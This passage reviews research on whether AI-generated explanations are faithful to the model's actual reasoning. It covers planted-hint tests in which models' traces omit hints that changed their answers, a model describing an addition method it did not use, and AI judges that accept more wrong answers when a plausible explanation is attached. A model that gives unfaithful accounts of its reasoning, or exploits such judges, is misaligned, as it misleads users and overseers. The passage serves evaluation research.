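A more direct approach is to ask people how faithful a rationale seems and compare their ratings with a measurement of its actual faithfulness. Aziz's 2026 master's thesis at LUT University, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, tried this with hate-speech detection. Eight people rated 100 classifications, each in four versions, for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness, which gave 9,600 ratings. One version showed only the label from BERT, an older language model. The other three added an explanation by a GPT model, and in one of these the GPT model was also given estimates of how much each word had contributed to BERT's decision.

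The correlations between rated and measured faithfulness were all below 0.03. People also trusted the system almost as much when its classification was wrong, with average ratings at 96 to 98 per cent of those for correct classifications. Every version with an explanation scored well above the label alone (d between 0.48 and 0.67).

The near-zero correlations show that the ratings didn't track agreement with the human annotators. They don't show that people can't recognise faithfulness, because Aziz scored explanations by how well they matched the words annotators had marked as the reason a post was hateful, and the classifier's reasons may have been different. If BERT had relied on an irrelevant word, a faithful explanation would have scored badly. With only eight raters, even the lack of correlation may not hold for other people.

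In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), Sharma, Siu and colleagues told a model to make some of its explanations false, so they didn't need to measure whether those explanations were faithful. Their 99 participants imagined being reporters getting help with headlines from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Some responses explained the headline, and others gave a deliberately false explanation. Participants first rated each response by itself and then ranked groups of responses by how much they trusted them.

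Participants ranked false explanations below ordinary ones. In the separate ratings, response style had no detectable effect on trust (p = 0.60), and average scores were close to 4 out of 5. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people may spot a misleading explanation when they can compare it with others, but are poor at catching one when they see it alone. This weakness would matter a great deal for chatbot users, who normally see only one response.

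The ratings are weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. The p-value comes from a test of all 11 response styles together. The researchers compared pairs of styles only when the overall test was significant, so they never tested whether false and ordinary explanations received different ratings. Failing to detect a difference also doesn't show that trust was equal, although it suggests that any difference was small compared with the large differences in the rankings.

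The rankings also don't show that people can detect unfaithfulness by comparing explanations. A model that has to invent a false reason may write a less sensible one, and readers could rank it lower for that without knowing how the model chose the headline. Some of the false explanations referred to randomly chosen articles, which would be easy to notice. The ordinary explanations may also have been unfaithful. The researchers assumed they were accurate and list this assumption as a key limitation.

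Participants ranked explanations written after the headline at least as high as those written before it. Only an explanation written before the headline could have shaped it, but participants apparently didn't rank explanations higher for this.

### Greater confidence, similar predictions

People who understand how a model makes decisions should be able to predict what it will do next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with 28 volunteers and GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw a question, the answer from a "robot" and a related question, then predicted the robot's answer to the related question rather than the correct one. In the second phase, they also saw an explanation from GPT-4, either a trace or a post-hoc one.

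| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the prediction (1–5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Confidence rose by more than a quarter of the scale's range, but accuracy rose by only 2 points. Each accuracy figure comes from about 700 predictions. If these were independent, the gain would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the explanations may have made people slightly worse at prediction or up to about 7 points better. Accuracy was unchanged for one of the seven kinds of related question and fell slightly for another, although Hong and Roth describe the improvement as consistent.

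Participants became much more confident without becoming much more accurate. The explanations may not account for all of the rise in confidence, because they always came in the second phase, when participants had already had practice, and no group went through both phases without them. The study also can't show whether participants were overconfident, because a rating on a 5-point scale doesn't translate into a percentage.

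Participants' written reasons give some idea of why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also settled the related question, but not when that question changed a condition the explanation never mentioned. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers' work with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would classify police officers' work as dangerous.

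AI models that did the same prediction task gained much more from the explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. But the models could decline to guess when the information seemed insufficient, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often once they had an explanation. Results with AI predictors are a poor guide to how much an explanation will help a person.

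### Hints that the rationale leaves out

Mistaking a convincing rationale for a faithful one would do little harm if most rationales were faithful. Researchers disagree about whether they are, partly because they define faithfulness differently. Barez and colleagues treat four properties as necessary for faithfulness. The steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend only on the stated reasoning, the rationale must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. Soundness is an odd requirement, since a faithful account of bad reasoning would be unsound. Barez and colleagues concede that this requirement isn't strict.

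When researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, they found that it combined calculation with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. This explanation was unfaithful, but it convinces readers because it is how people learn to add at school.

Most of the evidence comes from tests that use planted hints. A researcher adds a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that points to a wrong answer, and looks for cases where the model switches to that answer. The rationale counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per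 cent of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

The models were least likely to acknowledge a supposed earlier answer of their own (35.5 per cent) and most likely to acknowledge information from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4 per cent). By a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of traces and 28.6 per cent of final responses mentioned the hint. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Users who see only the final response would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements. Young suggests that the models suppress them, but final responses may leave out the hint simply because they are short.

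The rates depend heavily on how the traces are judged. Young's main figures come from a Claude model that judged whether each trace relied on the hint. A second method, which accepted many traces on keywords alone, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. For hints about a professor's opinion, the main method gave 53.9 per cent and the second gave 97.3 per cent. The rates also depend on how the hints are worded. The main method gave 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, whereas an earlier study by other researchers, with less explicit hints, found 39 per cent.

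The test can also count a faithful trace as unfaithful. Adding any text to a question may change a model's answer, so some models may have chosen the hinted option for another reason. A trace that left out the hint would then be faithful. Young ran each question once with each hint and did not test irrelevant added text for comparison, which would have shown how often this happens.

Zaman and Srivastava make a more basic objection. A short text can't report everything that happens in a large network, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They looked for evidence by generating many traces for the same question. If n traces led to the hinted answer and c of them mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen traces mentions it is:

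1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to almost 90 per cent at k = 16 for one small model but stayed below 50 per cent for two others. More attempts made little difference with these models when the hint was hidden data or black squares beside an option.

This is weak support for the traces. If each trace had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. A user who sees a single trace would still find no mention of the hint 87 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one mention can't fall as the number of traces, k, grows, and it would rise even if the mentions were random. The steady rise with k is therefore not the evidence against chance mentions that Zaman and Srivastava take it to be.

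Their mediation analysis is stronger. It separates the influence of a hint into a part that goes through the trace and a part that bypasses it. Let x be the question and x′ the question with a hint, c a trace written without the hint and c′ a trace written with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions:

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

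To measure the indirect effect, the researchers gave the model a trace that the hint had influenced, but not the hint itself. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The traces had helped produce the answer even though the judge had found no mention of the hint in them. However, the judge missed about two-thirds of the traces that did mention a hint. The researchers repeated their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and found the same pattern.

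So a trace can pass one of Barez and colleagues' tests and fail another, because it can help produce the answer and still leave out the most important cause. In the walking example, the user's opening remark might lead the model to dwell on the survey's strengths, and that text might then lead it to say yes. The trace would have helped produce the answer, but the reader would still wrongly conclude that the model said yes only because of the survey.

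Nobody can observe a model's whole decision process and compare a rationale with it. Sun points out that researchers therefore rely on indirect measures with different assumptions, so their conclusions can change with the task and the model.

### Explanations that help to predict the model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid planted hints and ask how much an explanation reveals about a model's other decisions. They took cases from real datasets, such as descriptions of heart patients, and had 18 models classify them and explain their answers. Five other AI models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two details. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

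gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain was between 11 and 37 per cent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in raw accuracy. The researchers drew the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users.

An explanation can help predict a system's behaviour without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong. Mayne and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing models' own explanations with those from other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that it contains some information about the model that a plausible explanation from another model would lack.

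The same formula gives a gain of about 5 per cent for the people in Hong and Roth's study: (0.634 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614) = 0.05. People may be worse than AI models at using explanations, but the tasks also differed. An explanation that mentions a patient's age is easy to apply to a similar patient of a different age, but one about mail carriers doesn't establish how the model would answer a question about the police.

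Even among AI predictors, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five to the wrong prediction. The rate was about 7 per cent for the most capable models. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers were equal it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

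## Testing the effect of wording, with human and AI judges

An explanation like GPT-5.2's in the car example could get a high rating and still mislead people about what the model will do next, so an experiment on wording has to measure more than ratings. It also needs texts that differ only in their wording, and few studies of AI rationales have used such texts.

### A matched experiment

Suppose researchers build a simple program that answers questions about sleep from survey results. The program says walking after dinner helps people fall asleep if the walkers in the survey fell asleep at least 10 minutes sooner than everyone else. It ignores how many people took part. The researchers wrote this rule, so they know which explanations of the program's answers are faithful to it.

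| | Plain wording | Causal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cites what the program used | "The survey covered 2,000 adults. The answer is yes, and walkers fell asleep 12 minutes sooner." | "The survey covered 2,000 adults. The answer is yes because walkers fell asleep 12 minutes sooner." |
| Cites what the program ignored | "Walkers fell asleep 12 minutes sooner. The answer is yes, and the survey covered 2,000 adults." | "Walkers fell asleep 12 minutes sooner. The answer is yes because the survey covered 2,000 adults." |

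All four versions contain the same facts, and within each row the only change is from "and" to "because". Only the bottom-right version makes a false claim about the program, so readers who have worked out the rule should think "because" makes that rationale worse. A claim about people, such as "walkers fall asleep sooner because exercise relaxes the body", would need its own pair of texts.

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) used a transparent program for a similar reason. The program classified restaurant reviews as positive or not by adding up scores for their words, so explanations based on those scores were faithful by design. A language model would be more realistic, but researchers could only estimate the faithfulness of its rationales, for example by deleting text or planting hints.

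The researchers would write such rationales for perhaps 24 habits, such as evening walks and warm baths, whose effects on sleep are already known from controlled trials. If the program is right about 12 of them and wrong about the other 12, the experiment can also measure the false acceptance rate.

A few days before the experiment, participants rate how likely each habit is to help, with the habits mixed into a longer list of unrelated claims. This measures each participant's own prior belief, whereas Palta and colleagues had to use other people's ratings as their baseline. At the start of the experiment, participants study 20 of the program's past answers without rationales, so they have a chance to work out the rule. They then read a rationale, decide whether the answer is right, and earn a bonus if they decide correctly. Finally, they rate the rationale's quality and how accurately it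 describes what the program used.

The order of tasks and ratings should be the same for both wordings, because a task can change the ratings that follow it. Shymanski and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people rated their own understanding of a system lower after being tested on it.

Participants also need to notice the difference in wording. Researchers could check this by asking them at the end whether the text gave the 12 minutes as the reason for the answer. Suppose 50 per cent of those who read "and" say yes, compared with 90 per cent of those who read "because". The wording changed the interpretation of only 40 per cent of readers. If it affects ratings only through this interpretation, an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations means an effect of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 standard deviations among those readers. If the two percentages were equal, researchers could learn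 little about causal wording from finding no effect on ratings.

### The regression model

Let y be the rating that reader i gives to the rationale for habit j. The model is:

y = β₀ + β₁C + β₂B + β₃F + β₄(C × B) + β₅(C × F) + uᵢ + vⱼ + wⱼC + e

C is ½ for "because" and −½ for "and". F is ½ if the rationale cites what the program used and −½ if it does not. B is the reader's prior belief about the habit, minus the average. The term uᵢ allows for some readers giving higher ratings than others, and vⱼ allows for some habits attracting higher ratings than others. The term wⱼ lets the effect of wording differ between habits, and e is the remaining variation.

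| Coefficient | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| β₁ | Does "because" change ratings on average? |
| β₂ | Do believers give higher ratings, whatever the wording? |
| β₃ | Do readers rate faithful rationales higher? |
| β₄ | Does the effect of "because" depend on prior belief? |
| β₅ | Does the effect of "because" depend on whether the rationale is faithful? |

If B is coded as ½ for believers and −½ for doubters, β₁ would be the main effect of 0.5 points in the first set of invented ratings of the walking rationale, and β₄ would be the interaction of 0.6 points.

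The researchers would fit the model separately to quality and to perceived faithfulness. If "because" makes any rationale sound like an account of the program, β₁ will be positive for perceived faithfulness and β₅ will be close to zero. If readers check the claim against the program's past answers, β₅ will be positive.

Acceptance is a yes or a no, so it needs a different form. Let R be ½ when the program's answer is right and −½ when it is wrong. Leaving out the terms for belief, faithfulness, readers and habits, the model is:

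z(probability of accepting) = γ₀ + γ₁C + γ₂R + γ₃(C × R)

Here z is the function from signal detection theory. The coefficient γ₂ is the average sensitivity d′, and γ₃ is the change in d′ when "and" becomes "because". A positive γ₁ means that "because" makes people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

### How many readers?

Suppose each person reads one rationale and causal wording raises ratings by 0.3 standard deviations. With N people in two equal groups, the standard error of the difference is 2 / √N. An experiment has an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, if the true effect is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Therefore:

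N = 4 × 2.8² / 0.3² = 348

That is about 350 people. Now suppose the effect is 0.3 among doubters and zero among believers, with equal numbers of each. The interaction is again 0.3, but its estimate combines four group averages, each based on only a quarter of the people, so its standard error is 4 / √N:

N = 16 × 2.8² / 0.3² = 1,394

The experiment needs about 1,400 people. With only 350, it would detect the interaction about 29 per cent of the time. The average effect is also harder to detect than before. It is now 0.15, the average of 0.3 and zero, so detecting it also takes about 1,400 people. If the wording instead shifted the two groups by 0.3 in opposite directions, the interaction would be 0.6 and 350 people would be enough.

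A within-subject design, in which each person reads one rationale in each wording, needs fewer people because it removes stable differences between generous and harsh raters. The saving depends on r, the correlation between one person's two ratings:

N = 2(1 − r) × 2.8² / 0.3²

| What the experiment has to detect | One rationale each | Two each, r = 0.3 | Two each, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of 0.3 in everyone | 350 | 120 | 90 |
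| Interaction, effect of 0.3 in half of readers | 1,400 | 490 | 350 |

The two rationales must be about different habits, or readers would spot the changed word. The researchers would swap the wordings between habits for half of the participants. Seeing both wordings could still make people rate one lower by comparison, which may have happened in the experiment by Colombo and colleagues. Analysing only each person's rating of the first rationale they read would avoid this, but would require a sample as large as in the between-subjects design.

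More readers cannot make up for too few habits. Suppose the effect of wording varies between habits with a standard deviation of 0.2. With two habits, this variation alone gives the average effect a standard error of 0.2 / √2 = 0.14. Detecting an effect of 0.3 with 80 per cent power requires a standard error of about 0.107, so no number of readers would be enough. With 24 habits, the experiment needs only about 17 per cent more readers than the table shows.

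Testing three outcomes also increases the chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5 per cent significance level by three corrects for this and raises the number of people needed from 350 to about 465. Researchers who expect no effect need a different calculation. If the true effect is zero, a study with two groups needs about 380 people in total to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 0.3 in either direction.

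### What the ratings measure

The experiment records acceptance separately because trust ratings predict behaviour only moderately well. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in an AI system and how often they followed its advice. Trust therefore accounted for about 18 per cent (0.425²) of the variation in reliance. Trust correlated more weakly (0.26) with how often people used the AI's explanation. People who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the system less, and one participant described checking its claims because they lacked trust in it.

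Researchers don't always agree on what a scale measures. Sun reports the same figures but treats the trust questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance". On that interpretation, the correlation of 0.425 is between how much people say they rely on the AI and how much they actually rely on it.

Scales with different names can also overlap. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people compared two kinds of explanation for an AI's verdicts on fake product reviews. Their scores for satisfaction, trust, understandability and decision support overlapped strongly. This is not surprising, because the questions were similar. People had to say which explanation made them believe the AI was right (a trust item), which made them feel more confident (decision support) and which convinced them more (persuasiveness). The understandability scale included an item on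 how transparent the AI's decision process seemed, which is closer to perceived faithfulness. With these scales, an apparent effect of "because" on "understanding" could be an effect on perceived faithfulness.

Schuff and colleagues developed a more specific scale for perceived predictability, which is how well people feel they can predict a system. They started with 60 statements and kept six, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They then showed 200 people examples of the review program's decisions, with heatmaps, bar charts or no explanation, and asked them to predict its decisions on new sentences. For some participants, the program included random noise.

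| Change to the system | Perceived predictability | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of explanation | Changed (p = 0.03) | No detectable change (p = 0.24) |
| Random noise | No detectable change (p = 0.67) | Fell (p < 0.01) |

The heatmaps and bar charts contained the same information about how much each word mattered, so this was a framing experiment with explanations of known faithfulness. People who saw heatmaps felt better able to predict the program than people who saw bar charts, but they trusted it less. Yet across all participants, perceived predictability and trust were positively correlated (0.56). Two correlated scales can therefore respond to a change of framing in opposite directions, so one can't be used as a substitute for the other.

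Scores on the perceived predictability scale had a correlation of only 0.05 with correct predictions, so the scale does not measure how well people can actually predict the system. Schuff and colleagues report that the scores do predict correctness, but their model also adjusts for trust and other ratings, and people with higher trust made fewer correct predictions. The result for format is less certain because, with about 50 people per type of explanation, the experiment could easily have missed a medium effect on correct predictions.

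### AI judges and plausible explanations

Recruiting 1,400 people is expensive, while AI judges can rate thousands of explanations in an afternoon. Developers already use them to evaluate and train models. But their verdicts can also change when an answer comes with an explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 14 models that judged answers to questions about medical images, charts and photographs. The explanation varied while the image, question and answer stayed the same. GPT-5.4 mini had written all the answers and explanations, and 96 of the 180 answers in the main set were wrong.

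| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The average false acceptance rate rose from 57.6 per cent with no explanation to 70.3 per cent with a plain justification. The judges also accepted more right answers, and their average sensitivity did not change detectably. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed most of the change. People reacted similarly in the experiment with the fictional system Theta, where explanations mainly made them more willing to agree.

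Explanations swayed the judges by supporting the particular answer, not simply by adding text. Generic explanations with no specific content made the judges slightly more likely to reject answers, and explanations taken from other questions made them much more likely to. Even on easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93 per cent of the time, persuasive arguments reduced the rejection of wrong answers from 84 to 77 per cent.

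Models differed widely. The eight open models rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations. Two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more of them, although Luna became more likely to accept wrong answers on a separate set of images. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average but not with every model. Researchers therefore need to test the particular judge they plan to use.

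*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in a task without images. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged whether forecasts of a household's electricity use were reliable. The researchers had corrupted the data behind half of the forecasts.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound forecasts judged reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Corrupted forecasts judged unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

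Lukassen and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced the judges' ability to detect unreliable forecasts. But the same percentages give a d′ of 1.12 without explanations and 1.08 with them. With explanations, the judges were about as good at telling reliable forecasts from unreliable ones, but more inclined to call any forecast reliable. That can still do harm, because they missed 85 per cent of the corrupted forecasts with explanations, compared with 70 per cent without.

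They also report that explanations taken from other weeks raised the judges' confidence about as much as the right ones, and infer that the presence of text alone raises confidence. The evidence for this is weak. The rise with mismatched explanations was not quite significant (p = 0.051). For the right explanations, one experiment found a significant rise (p = 0.002), but another that made the same comparison did not (p = 0.62).

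### Do AI judges rate explanations as people do?

An easily swayed AI judge could still be a good substitute for people if the same things swayed people to the same degree. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4's average ratings with those of 48 people. Both rated four text explanations on eight qualities, such as clarity and faithfulness. The explanations were for predictions about which customers would leave a telephone company. The correlation across the 32 pairs of averages was 0.69.

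Some of this agreement may come from differences between the questions rather than between the explanations. If people and GPT-5.4 both give high marks for clarity and low marks for helping users to act, their ratings will correlate even if they disagree about which explanation is best. When each quality was considered separately, the correlations ranged from 1.00 for transparency to −0.89 for helping users to act. Each correlation is based on only four explanations, and two random rankings of four items match perfectly one time in 24.

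GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with people's, but this agreement does not make them accurate. The researchers also removed the inputs that the explanations ranked as most important and measured how much the predictions changed. GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of −0.13 with the results of this test. The prompt included the name of the method that had produced each explanation, and the method accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the ratings. GPT-5.4 may have rated the methods partly by reputation.

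AI judges also vary much less than people do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, had 38 people rate two kinds of explanation for a program that classified iris flowers, and a version with no explanation. They also ran GPT-4o and a Mistral model 38 times each. The test statistic for differences in how understandable they found the versions was 22.9 for people and 5,385 for GPT-4o. By these figures, the version shown accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in people's ratings and 99 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's.

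Repeated runs of one model share the same knowledge and tastes, so 38 runs are not equivalent to 38 readers. GPT-4o's ratings of the two kinds of explanation differed significantly on all five questions, while people's ratings did not differ significantly on any. A researcher who used GPT-4o's ratings to plan an experiment would recruit far too few people. Explanations also affected how accurately people classified the flowers but made no detectable difference to GPT-4o's accuracy, so GPT-4o's results could not have shown whether explanations helped people. Wang and colleagues conclude that such models are not ready to replace human judges.

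### Simulated readers

A researcher could ask a model to answer as a particular reader instead of giving its own verdict. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with 391 people in Britain. Participants gave their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their views again. Six language models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and first answers.

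Half of the participants saw each topic worded as a statement in favour, and half saw the opposite statement. On shootouts and weight-loss drugs, people's first answers showed more support when the statement was in favour. The wording had no detectable effect on how far people changed their minds after reading the comments, but three of the models did show such an effect on at least one topic. The average changes in support for basic income, on a five-point scale, were as follows.

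| | Statement in favour | Statement against |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.43 | −0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.54 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.50 | −0.13 |

A researcher who relied on simulated readers could therefore report a framing effect that real readers don't show. With just under 200 people per framing, the study would usually have detected an effect of 0.3 standard deviations in people, but it could have missed a smaller one. The study varied the framing of the statement that people responded to, not of the comments or an AI rationale, so the result doesn't show how models would simulate reactions to "because".

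The simulations had other faults that matter for an experiment on wording. The models changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and their rankings of how convincing the comments were had no relation to people's rankings. When the models had to guess a participant's first answer from the demographic and personality data, all six failed to reproduce the final answers. A simulated study of prior belief would therefore have to start from real people's beliefs, which removes much of the saving.

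AI judges are still useful for preparing an experiment. They can flag rationales that differ in more than wording, or pick out promising variants from hundreds of candidates. But the experiment itself needs human judges to estimate how wording affects people.

### From ratings to training

If causal wording raises ratings, training models on those ratings could make them use more causal wording. Developers often collect choices between pairs of responses, fit a reward model that predicts the choices, and train the chatbot to produce responses with high predicted reward. In a common version of this method, the first response's reward minus the second's is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that a rater prefers the first.

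Suppose again that causal wording raises ratings by 0.3 standard deviations. A causal rationale would then beat an otherwise equal plain one about 58 times in 100, which gives a difference in reward of ln(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.32. Training usually penalises the model for moving too far from the original model. If that penalty has strength λ, fully optimised training multiplies the odds of causal wording by e^(0.32/λ).

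If the model started with causal wording in half of its rationales, it would end up using it in 58 per cent with λ = 1 and 96 per cent with λ = 0.1. A slight preference among raters can thus make the wording nearly universal without making the answers more accurate or the rationales more faithful. Raters who also reward correct answers would push the model towards accuracy, but it is usually easier for the model to change its wording than to solve a problem.

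This calculation is hypothetical, and the evidence covers only part of it. Cai and colleagues found that explanations make AI judges accept more wrong answers, but their persuasive arguments worked no better on average than plain justifications. Across 41 persuasion techniques, the amount of rhetoric was unrelated to how many more wrong answers the judges accepted. Training on these judges might therefore reward plausible explanations without rewarding more forceful ones. Because training compares candidate responses with one another, a plausible explanation gives a response no advantage if all the others have equally plausible ones.

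Lukassen and colleagues conjecture that optimising explanations for quality scores may also optimise them for persuasiveness. Neither team trained a model on its judges' verdicts. Researchers could test the conjecture directly by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with the original ratings and one with ratings from which they had subtracted the estimated effect of wording, β₁C. If the first copy used more causal wording than the second but gave no more right answers and did no better on deletion tests of faithfulness, the original ratings would have rewarded the wording itself.
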